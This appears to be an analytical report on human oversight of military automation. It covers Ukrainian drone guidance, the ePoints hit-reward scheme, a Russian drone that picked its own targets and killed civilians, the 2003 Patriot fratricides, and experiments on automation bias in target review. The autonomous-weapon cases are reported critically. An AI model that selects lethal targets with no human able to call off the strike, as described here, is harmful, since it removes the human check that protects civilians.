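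Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gave a more optimistic estimate. According to Breaking Defense's (2025) summary of her work, drones with such guidance were three or four times as likely to hit as ordinary ones, and Ukraine wanted to raise their share of its purchases from 0.5 percent to at least half within a year. The multiplier can't hold everywhere, because a team that already hits 40 percent of its targets can't quadruple that rate. The hit rate of Jajcay's team would have risen from 43 to about 62 percent if software had saved every sortie lost to Russian jamming and those drones had then done as well as the others.

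The technology has spread. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, says its large-scale use began in 2025 on FPV drones and in 2026 on longer-range drones, which attack supply roads. He thinks it has largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay described. Miss rates for 2026 are hard to find, though. The President of Ukraine counted 819,737 targets hit by drones in a year, and The Kyiv Independent (2026) quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, as reporting more than 151,200 targets destroyed in March 2026, but neither figure includes drones that missed.

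### What the pilot can still stop

Suppose a pilot attacking a van on a supply road notices late that there are children in it. Whether he can still spare them depends on how much of the flight he has handed over to software.

| How he attacks | What he decides | When he can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Flying by hand | Where the drone goes, all the way in | Until impact, or until he loses the link |
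| Marking a target for terminal guidance | Which object the drone should follow | Reliably until he marks it; afterwards only if the link holds and the module accepts an override |
| Confirming a box drawn by software | Whether the detection is a real target | Reliably until he confirms; afterwards as with terminal guidance |
| Supervising several drones | Which attacks to allow or interrupt | Until each drone commits itself, if he gets to it in time |
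| Launching a drone with no link | Where to send it and what it should look for | Until launch |

If the pilot flies by hand at 25 metres per second and sees the children from 100 metres away, he has four seconds to pull up. With terminal guidance, he may have marked the van from 450 metres, leaving the software to fly for about 18 seconds. He can call off the attack during that time only if the link holds, and the army bought the guidance module because the link often fails. His last dependable chance to refuse is therefore when he marks the van, while it is still small on his screen.

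Guidance also lets pilots attack targets they could not have reached before. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* cites a Reuters report about a pilot who hit what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away and said he would have had no chance of doing so without guidance. The software probably makes pilots more likely to hit a correctly chosen target, but it does not help a pilot who has marked the wrong van.

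The Hornet attack drone's software draws boxes around possible targets, so the pilot no longer has to find them himself. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2026) describes an operator who confirms which of the detected targets are real. Rob Lee told ChinaTalk that units can fit a Hornet with a Starlink satellite terminal. A satellite link may last longer near the ground than an FPV's radio, so a pilot with more automation could remain able to call off an attack for longer than one who flies by hand, if the drone's designers let him.

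Supervising several drones makes the veto harder to use, even with perfect links. If five drones find the same convoy and begin their final approach together, each 16 seconds from impact, a supervisor who needs five seconds to check each picture can check only three of the five. He could check more if the drones found targets at different times, but vehicles on a supply road tend to travel together.

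This is still mostly a problem for the future. A standard FPV team has four people for one attack drone: a pilot, a navigator, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and someone flying a second drone to spot the target. Lee said in an earlier ChinaTalk interview that people had been promising him swarms "this year" for two years. Shashank Joshi of The Economist explained there that drones in a true swarm coordinate by radio, and that their signals interfere more as the swarm grows. Kostiuk and colleagues likewise found small teams of people and machines more workable than autonomous swarms.

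### Drones that nobody could call off

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. One was Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. People had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, according to Kramer's New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). Near the station, the drone was meant to choose the exact target itself, probably propane tanks, but it crashed into a wall and exploded.

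The evidence is fairly good. Ukrainian investigators found no antenna that an operator could have used to reach the drone, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that none of the half-dozen drones in the group was transmitting. The onboard computer, an Nvidia module that costs a few hundred dollars, was unencrypted, so investigators could view the terrain images it used to navigate and the code for the kinds of object it was to attack. Reporters photographed such modules in two other Russian drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Outsiders still depend on Ukrainian officials and the experts who examined the wreckage for what they know about the drone that killed Bubynets.

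Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Her March 2025 CSIS paper, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, had said that drones in this war typically did not find, select and engage targets by themselves, which is probably still true of most of them.

Ukraine has also experimented with autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports a drone developer's claim that, around mid-2024, ten Ukrainian drones near Chasiv Yar cut their links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed this claim. Fedorov did confirm tests in Crimea of systems that select their own targets, and Meduza noted that nobody had reported deaths from those tests.

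People chose to attack a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and trained the software to recognize propane tanks, so the lack of a human to stop the machine does not fully explain the attack. A Russian pilot with a perfect video link might have flown into the tanks on purpose. The power to stop an attack protects civilians only if the person who holds it wants to protect them. But because the weapon had no antenna, there was no chance that someone would see the student running and change his mind.

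Kramer also reports the argument that weapons should have more AI because a drone with a camera could call off a strike based on what it detects, which an artillery shell can't do. That could save many lives if designers program in conditions for calling off a strike. The Zaporizhzhia drone apparently had only a list of things to attack.

### Points for confirmed hits

Most Ukrainian drone pilots can still decline a strike, but their units have a material reason to carry it out, because the government rewards confirmed hits with ePoints that buy equipment. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency* counts more than 400 participating units, a public leaderboard and over 800 products. Between January and late April 2026, units received more than 181,000 drones, robots, jammers and other items this way, according to *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were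 supplied* (2026) from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

Officials use the points to change what pilots attack. In the autumn of 2025 they doubled the reward for killing or gravely wounding a Russian soldier, because the Russians had pulled their vehicles back and were sending small groups of infantry. Strikes on Russian drone pilots now earn twice as many points as strikes on infantrymen, according to *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. DroneXL (2026) describes higher rewards for strikes at longer range, which encourage units to attack supplies and drone crews.

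The scheme seems to work as intended. Low (2026), in *Ukraine's "e-Points" Are Steering Drone Teams Towards Higher Value Targets*, reposted a Business Insider article in which Kateryna Stepanenko, of the Institute for the Study of War, said that soldiers used to focus on whatever was in front of them. They now have a reason to attempt harder targets, such as trucks more than 100 kilometres behind the front. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot, agreed that the points were "absolutely" changing what units attacked, and called them "a lifeline". Part of the decision about whom to attack has therefore moved from the pilot to the officials who set the point values.

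That is not necessarily bad, because a general staff can see that fuel trucks matter more this month than another abandoned tank, and a pilot often can't. It becomes a problem when a pilot has doubts. The Inquirer's article opens with footage from April 2026 that the Spartan Brigade submitted for points. A Russian soldier sees the drone when it has almost reached him, throws his hands up and starts to run. Then the video cuts out, and a second drone films his body.

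Raised hands may mean surrender, which would make the attack unlawful, or just panic. A soldier who is only running away remains a lawful target. The pilot had a moment to decide which he was seeing, and if software was already steering the drone, he may no longer have had a choice. If he had broken off, his unit would have earned nothing for that attack and might have lost a drone.

Nothing in the footage shows that points affected this pilot, and soldiers had plenty of reasons to kill the enemy before the points system existed. The current point values are classified, so outsiders can't compare the reward for a kill with any reward for taking a prisoner. Still, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence quotes Fedorov as saying that "the more targets they destroy, the more points they earn". An army that wants its pilots to use their veto should at least ensure that a justified refusal doesn't leave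 the unit worse equipped.

Because the scheme requires at least two supporting videos for each claim, it also produces a record of the last seconds of many attacks, often filmed by a second drone with a steadier view. The officials who check these videos for hits could also check them for signs of surrender.

### The Patriot crews of 2003

Air-defence crews have had the job of stopping a machine for much longer than drone pilots have. On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as theirs. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

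The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported several causes in 2004. The Patriot's criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile were very broad, and nobody had narrowed them to fit the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't check the track against the wider air picture. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognizing false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft changed course.

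Ten days later, the operator of another Patriot battery brought it to "ready" without realizing that it was in auto-fire mode, and it shot down the US Navy F/A-18. In a 2005 report on the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticized the identification equipment and the poor sharing of information between units. The board also thought that the system's largely automatic operation suited a war with heavy missile attacks, not this one, and recommended more involvement and control by operators.

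The board's numbers help explain why. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been friendly aircraft. A crew that trusts the system because it is right about 9,999 sorties in 10,000 is therefore overestimating how reliable its alarms are.

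More human control alone would probably not have saved the Tornado. The operators who shot it down already had the power to hold fire, but in the minute they had to decide, they concluded that a missile was coming at them. They had no one to tell them that a British aircraft was on its way home.

### How many seconds are left

Many crews have much less than a minute. A simple time budget shows how little:

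time left for a person = detection range ÷ closing speed − time to classify − time to intercept

An object that radar detects at 10 kilometres, approaching at 300 metres per second, will arrive in about 33 seconds. If the system needs 10 seconds to classify it and an interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach it, an operator has about 8 seconds to notice the alarm, doubt it, check it and refuse the launch.

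| Approaching object | Detection range | Closing speed | Time left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller-driven Shahed drone | 10 km | 50 m/s | 175 seconds |
| Jet-powered Geran-4 drone | 10 km | 167 m/s | 35 seconds |
| Fast aircraft or cruise missile | 10 km | 300 m/s | 8 seconds |
| The same, hidden by a hill until 7 km | 7 km | 300 m/s | None |
| The same, with a better radar | 20 km | 300 m/s | 42 seconds |

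The ranges are hypothetical, and every row allows the same 25 seconds for classifying and intercepting. The Geran-4's speed is the upper end of the range in Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*. Because the 25 seconds are fixed, doubling the detection range gives the person five times as long to decide, so a better radar may do more for human judgment than a rule requiring approval. These times also assume a single object, and a crew that faces four at once has about two seconds for each.

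Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* describes a new Ukrainian interceptor drone that automates 95 percent of the interception of a Shahed. The operator picks a target from a live display and gives the command, and the drone then flies out, recognizes the Shahed and homes in without further human input. A small drone might need two minutes to reach its target, which would leave the operator 70 seconds to act against a Shahed detected 10 kilometres away. To have any time at all against the faster Geran-4, the operator would need to detect it more than 20 kilometres away.

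The formula assumes that a launch can't be reversed. If the operator can abort the interceptor in flight, he gets most of those two minutes back. He can launch first, since waiting might be fatal, and identify the target while the interceptor is in flight. For air defences with slow interceptors, an abort button is probably more valuable than a longer pause before launch.

### Pilots with uncrewed wingmen

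Fighter pilots may soon have to supervise uncrewed jets while under attack themselves. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is developing such jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. Small Wars Journal describes the programme's approach as "compliance by design", in which engineers build legal and operational limits into the aircraft from the start. Machines take on more of the sensing and coordination, while a person still makes the final decision to use force.

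Suppose two wingmen each propose two targets, all approaching head-on from 60 kilometres away. If both sides fly at 300 metres per second, they close at 600 and meet in 100 seconds. Classifying the targets takes 10 seconds and a missile takes 40 to reach them, which leaves the pilot 50 seconds, or about 12 for each target, while he also flies his own aircraft. The F-15E that spared the Serbian church in 1999 carried a weapons officer as well as a pilot, so one man could watch the steeple while the other flew.

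A pilot can supervise uncrewed wingmen if he makes most of the decisions before the fight, for instance by allowing them to attack only aircraft that another sensor has identified as hostile. During the fight he mainly interrupts them, which he can do only while the communications link works. Under US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon that loses its link may not select new targets. It may still finish an attack that the pilot has already approved, so a pilot who expects jamming has a reason to approve fewer targets at a time.

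### When the drones can't fly

Unlike someone who supervises a machine, an operator who takes over from one has no machine to overrule. In Ukraine, this operator is often an infantryman. Wind, rain, snow and fog kept Jajcay's drones on the ground. In winter it was dark for 14 hours a day, and few of the first-person-view drones had night cameras. Ukrainian infantry spend most of their time acting as lookouts for drone teams, but Lee said that they may have to fight when the weather stops the drones.

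RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, which describes the front in August 2025, explains that Russian forces wait for bad weather once their infiltrators are in place and the Ukrainian drones are weakened. Groups on buggies, motorcycles and sometimes armoured vehicles then rush forward between Ukrainian units. Ukrainian assault troops also prefer bad weather. They like to attack at thermal crossover, the time of day when thermal cameras show little contrast, and jam Russian drones as they go, though the jamming also hampers their own drones.

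A lost satellite link can have an even wider effect. Kostiuk and colleagues think Ukraine couldn't keep up its present tempo without commercial satellites, and they warn about dependence on a single provider. Russia has made increasingly serious attempts to jam Starlink, according to ChinaTalk. One of Ukraine's best bomber-drone units has pilots in Kyiv who fly drones at the front hundreds of miles away. The distance protects the pilots, but if the link fails, they are too far away to help fight on the ground.

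These failures tend to happen all at once. If one drone in ten breaks down at random, a brigade can cope with a few spares, but fog grounds every drone in the valley. Each kilometre of front then depends on its five or six infantrymen, who may have been underground for months. Russians walking at three kilometres an hour could advance 12 kilometres in four hours of fog. Planners who look only at average drone availability will badly underestimate how many people they need on the worst days.

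RUSI found that Ukraine had relied on drones to make up for a shortage of recruits, which weakened its defences and made infiltration easier. The drones let Ukraine endure the shortage for longer, but relying mainly on one tool made its army easier for the Russians to plan against.

### Losing the skill to take over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants. Automation removes the routine work that keeps operators' skills fresh, but they must still step in when something unusual goes wrong. They then need to be better than the people who used to do the job all day, despite having had less practice. Hawley similarly warned that the role left to Patriot crews is hard to train for and to perform.

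Skilled drone pilots could well become scarce too. Jajcay thought it could take months to train a highly proficient FPV pilot, and even experienced ones routinely hit trees and power lines. Lee described the Hornet as very easy to fly. An army under pressure will sensibly train more people on the easier drone, and in a few years it may have few pilots who can fly the last 500 metres by hand when snow disrupts the software.

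The evidence of lost skill is stronger for infantry, though automation is only part of the cause. RUSI found that many Ukrainian units were stuck on the front line and could seldom rotate out to train or absorb new men. Lee said that few brigades had recent experience of attacking. In their assaults, drone operators may outnumber infantrymen by two or three to one.

Some fallbacks cost less than drones. Jajcay recommended well-trained mortar crews, which can work in fog and under jamming and can hit a target in less than five minutes, compared with about 15 for his drone team. A mortar shell cost under $100, against about $500 for an FPV sortie. During the fighting in Kursk, Ukrainian units also relied heavily on Javelins, which are shoulder-fired anti-tank missiles. But these weapons need trained people, and an army that transfers its mortarmen to drone units will have fewer people to fire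 mortars when fog grounds its drones.

Drills help if they include the failures that people will face. A brigade could train for a day each month without drones or satellite links, and an air-defence crew could practise on recordings in which most alarms are false. The British inquiry's criticism of the Patriot crew's training suggests that ordinary drills can do harm, since crews who practise only on real threats learn to fire at every symbol.

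Slower defaults also help when there is time for them. A battery can keep its launchers on standby until someone confirms a threat, which delays firing by a few seconds. As the F/A-18 case shows, this fails if the operator doesn't know that taking the launchers off standby will fire them.

The hardest choice is what a weapon should do when it loses contact. It could fly to an empty field and destroy itself, which would be safest for the children in the van. But then the Russians could defeat every drone by switching on a jammer, the problem that terminal guidance solved. The Pentagon's rule against selecting new targets after losing the link is a reasonable compromise, but it wouldn't save the children if the pilot saw them only after selecting their van as the target.

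### The veto and the rifle

Of the five conditions, independent information matters most to an operator who has to stop a machine, and it is often the easiest to improve. A drone pilot has it if a colleague is watching the target through another camera. The Patriot crew would have had it with a working radio link to headquarters. Extra seconds help an operator much less if he has nothing to check the machine against, because he will spend them looking at the same symbol.

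The drone pilot is less free to refuse than he appears on paper. A Patriot crew may kill two strangers if it wrongly fires, and may die if it wrongly holds fire. The drone pilot's own life seldom depends on a single attack, but his unit may want the points. Both can refuse until the launch or the click. After that, stopping the attack depends on an abort function and a link. They need to know when that moment is, and the operator in the F/A-18 case did not.

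The infantryman in the fog has the opposite problem. His refusal always takes effect, because no software will fire if he doesn't. He also sees and hears for himself, though he may have only a voice or a shape to go on. But he has only seconds to decide, he is exhausted, and his last real practice with a rifle may have been months ago. If a Russian comes out of the fog holding something, the infantryman has to decide whether it is a weapon, and he may be killed if he waits to be sure.

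## How well people check machine recommendations

A target reviewer or an air-defence crew can correct a machine only if they notice that it is wrong. Automation bias makes them less likely to notice. It can lead people to accept bad advice, or to overlook a missile launcher because the software drew no box around it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the USS *Vincennes* made this mistake in 1988 when they rejected their combat system's correct identification of the Iranian airliner.

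Attention also declines over a long watch, even in people who trust the machine as much as they should. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an experiment in which people looked for undersea threats with and without software cues that pointed out possible targets. Alert participants did no better with the cues. Tired participants with the cues detected as many threats as alert ones, but they were more confident in their false alarms.

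### Early experiments with civilians

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer, and did so 23 percent of the time.

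People with a modest background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after advice from the AI. They did so about 25 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points. These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how willing people were to follow the advice, not how often it misled them.

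*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to advice that was worthless by design. Participants watched eight images flash by, each marked as enemy or civilian for 0.65 seconds. They then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to say which mark it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, after which they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

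When a robot disagreed with their identification of someone as a civilian or an enemy, 135 participants in a laboratory reversed their answer in 58 percent of cases, and 423 people online did so in 67 percent. The online group had been right 65 percent of the time on their own, but after the robot disagreed they were right only 41 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. The robot had told them it could make mistakes. They mostly changed answers they were unsure of, and they were more reluctant to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

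### Experiments with cadets and serving personnel

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also young and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to check the AI's answer, cadets switched to follow wrong advice in 3.9 percent of all trials with AI advice, and civilians did so in 9.0 percent. When the researchers counted only the trials with bad advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent.

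The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference. That seems sensible. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and teaching about AI may explain the difference in bias between cadets and civilians, though they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent right in practice, while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The difference in bias remained after an adjustment for practice scores.

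Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make aversion a far bigger problem than bias. This figure is probably much too high, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who keeps a right answer in those trials has not rejected the advice. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and about 44 percent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 519 trials. The analysis covers 516, or nearly all of them.

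In the largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This aversion to software disappeared when the researchers provided more detailed information. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that he and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

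This is good evidence that officers don't automatically prefer a machine to a colleague. It is weaker evidence that they catch the machine's mistakes, because the comparison is with human analysts, not with the correct answers. Suppose an officer approves 95 of 100 nominations from analysts and 85 of 100 from software. By this measure he is averse to the software, but he may still approve most of its errors.

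The result also seems to conflict with the account of an Israeli officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each Lavender target. Both could be true, since nobody in the experiment had a commander demanding more targets. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such quick reviews were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had decided to accept.

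In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers video clips through the sight of a simulated remote gun and asked them to decide whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips carried labels like those of recognition software. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions. The trainees could see the person for themselves, and the researchers had warned them that labels might be inaccurate. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

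Advice can also change a choice that has no correct answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then decided how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians. About half the cadets changed their answers after this advice, at almost the same rate for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answers did so again. The study had no group without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway when asked a second time. Still, it is worrying that after three months with an adviser, cadets were so easily swayed in both directions.

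### Why the results differ

What participants could check the machine against explains much of the conflict between these findings. The cadets could look at the aircraft's wings and the Australians at the person on the screen, and machines rarely misled them. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of an image, and most deferred to a robot whose advice was random. A reviewer with a recent photograph of a warehouse is more like the cadets, while one with only the software's summary is more like Holbrook's participants.

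People sometimes fail to catch a wrong recommendation even when the evidence is in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82 to 46 percent. The participants were trained professionals doing a task from their own job, which makes the result more relevant to real work, although the suggestions were wrong unusually often.

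Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) found in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* that people relied more on a machine's answer when they had less time. The study gave 129 participants two, five or ten seconds to compare two faces before showing them the answer. This supports the concern about reviewers who have to clear hundreds of targets in a shift, though comparing faces is a different task from reviewing targets, and two seconds is shorter than any review that officers have described.

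There is less evidence on language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians using a language model showed automation bias, even when the model was wrong. Fluent, confident prose could well make the problem worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly. None of the military experiments described here tested officers on target summaries written by a language model.

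A ranked list can influence people before they accept or reject anything. When researchers shuffled a computer's list of possible fingerprint matches, examiners still spent longer on whichever print was at the top, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. A target list may also keep other targets, or the option of not striking, from ever reaching the reviewer, according to War on the Rocks. These experiments do not measure that effect.

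### A thousand nominations with a hundred errors

The number of errors left after review can depend heavily on the reviewer. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70 percent of the errors leaves 30, while one who mostly defers to the software and catches 10 percent leaves 90. Reviewers also reject some of the 900 correct nominations, and the table's rates for this are hypothetical too.

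| Reviewer | Wrong targets approved | Correct targets rejected | Total approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Defers: catches 10% of errors, rejects 1% of correct targets | 90 | 9 | 981 | 9.2% |
| Skilled: catches 70%, rejects 5% | 30 | 45 | 885 | 3.4% |
| Suspicious: catches 70%, rejects 30% | 30 | 270 | 660 | 4.5% |
| Rejects 70% at random | 30 | 630 | 300 | 10% |

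A reviewer who rejects targets at random can catch as many errors as a skilled one, but his approved list will be no more accurate than the original. So an armed force can't show that its staff review targets carefully just by publishing how many they reject. It would also have to find out how many of the rejected targets were real.

The worse a wrongful strike is compared with a missed target, the more correct targets a reviewer should be willing to lose. If *p* is the chance that a nomination is wrong, *H* the harm of a wrongful strike and *V* the value lost by sparing a real target, he should reject the nomination when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *V*. If a wrongful strike is 20 times as bad as a missed target, for example, he should reject any nomination with more than about a 5 percent chance of being wrong. One in ten nominations on this list is wrong, so he should reject every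 one for which he has no evidence beyond the software's recommendation.

Sparing a real target can lead to harm, for instance if it is a launcher about to fire at a city. But the law permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them, as Shereshevsky notes, and armies have always left many such targets alone.

The example assumes that the reviewer has a fair chance of noticing each error. Suppose 40 of the 100 errors come from an outdated file that he also consults, like the one that listed the school in Minab as a military site. He can't catch those, and if he catches 70 percent of the other 60, he leaves 58 errors instead of 30. A second reviewer helps much less if he uses the same file. About 45 errors would get past both reviewers, compared with 9 if their mistakes were independent.

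### Ways to make people check better

Researchers often suggest that people should make their own judgment before they see the machine's. Participants did this in the aircraft, drone-strike and face-matching experiments, and many still gave up their answers when the machine disagreed. None of these experiments had a comparison group that saw the machine's answer first, so the practice may help, but it is not enough on its own. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study in which measures that made people think more analytically reduced over-trust, but the task was planning healthy meals. Judging first also leaves a useful record of how often each reviewer switches to the software's answer.

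Requiring people to give reasons looks less promising. Tossell and colleagues asked their cadets to explain each choice after receiving advice, and the cadets justified their new positions by outcomes, duties, personal values or trust in the adviser. The study again had no comparison group, but people can usually find reasons for what they have just decided. Requiring a secondary source, as the House bill would, might be a better safeguard.

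Telling people how reliable the machine is has had mixed effects. Civilians in Horowitz and Kahn's survey followed an AI described as well tested only slightly more often than one still in testing, while the cadets distinguished between the two much more sharply. In the Israeli study, more detail about a recommendation reduced aversion and, according to *Black Box Warfare*, led to more thoughtful evaluation. But more trust is an improvement only if the recommendations are reliable. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

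Training on failures probably matters, though the direct evidence is thin. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 500 good nominations in a row may have stopped looking for a bad one. Airports deal with a similar problem by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage, and an army could plant known errors in its target lists, provided it reliably removed them before anyone fired. This would also let it measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Warnings alone can make people too distrustful, since the Australians who heard that labels might be wrong seem to have ignored the correct ones too.

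The face-matching experiment suggests that limits on workload would help, and the undersea one suggests that rest would too. Neither tested a limit on targets per shift, which is what a commander would have to impose. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the job itself so that people contribute at several points in the process. A target reviewer could, for example, choose which sources the software must consult before it makes a recommendation. The paper argues that people who can only let a process continue or halt it are especially prone to automation bias and fatigue, or may lack the courage to stop it. This argument is theoretical, and the paper does not test it on reviewers.

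### Are people any better without the machine?

One objection is that unaided people also judge badly in war. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, argued in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare machines with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps fear and anger out of his decisions. Decades of psychological research suggest that no soldier meets this standard.

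The experiments support him. Before any robot interfered, Holbrook's participants misidentified 28 percent of targets in the laboratory and 35 percent online. The Australian trainees did worse in one set of clips, where a person came out of a cabin holding either a rifle or a camera. If the model is an ordinary logit, the estimates that Dobos and colleagues published for the sharper video imply that trainees decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the person held a rifle but only about 29 percent when it was a camera, which means they shot most of the people holding cameras. In another set, where the harmless object was a phone, they were right more than 90 percent of the time.

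Personnel who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes, according to a reader who summarized the Israeli study's tables on the Schneier on Security post *AI for Military Support* (2026). A machine feels no desire for revenge, but it can produce the same effect if vengeful people set its limits.

Heller is right that critics should compare machines with real soldiers, but that comparison doesn't show whether a person adds anything as a checker. Someone with mediocre judgment can still be a useful check if he makes different mistakes from the machine, while a reviewer who agrees with everything adds nothing, however good the machine is. The pair can also do worse than the person alone, as happened when the random robot disagreed. Armies should therefore test the person, the machine and the two together on the same targets.

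Human errors also tend to be more scattered than software errors. This is a reason to keep human checks even where the software is more accurate on average, as long as the reviewers don't all defer to it.

### From the laboratory to a combat staff

Civilian experiments are better evidence that people over-trust machines than of how often this happens in a military headquarters. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures. Their participants had no training in it and never learned whether they had been right. The West Point results suggest that future officers may be considerably harder to mislead, at least when they can check an answer by looking.

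Cadets answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit also differ from a combat staff. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed higher-ranking officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, but he measured what made them trust AI, not whether they noticed its mistakes. Real reviewers may be more careful because lives depend on them. But they may also be tired, short of time and under orders to find more targets, and they work in teams where each person may assume someone else has checked.

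Real software is also wrong much less often than the advice in these experiments. Holbrook's robot was no better than chance, and nearly a third of the later suggestions given to the radiologists were wrong. If a targeting system is right 98 times in 100, reviewers have good reason to trust it and little practice at catching its errors. Laboratory results could therefore understate how often experienced staff miss a rare error, even if they overstate how readily staff obey an obviously unreliable machine.

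## Responsibility when human judgment is thin

A reviewer who misses most of the software's rare errors does little to prevent bad strikes, but an armed force may still want the reviewer there to answer for those strikes, which a person can do without deciding much. Crootof and colleagues include bearing liability or blame among their nine reasons for putting a human in the loop.

### The moral crumple zone

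A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applied the term to people who are blamed when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. In her account, blaming them protects the technology's reputation.

Her main cases are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) called the crash the clearest example. Ice blocked the Airbus's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The computers also withdrew the protections that normally keep pilots from stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled.

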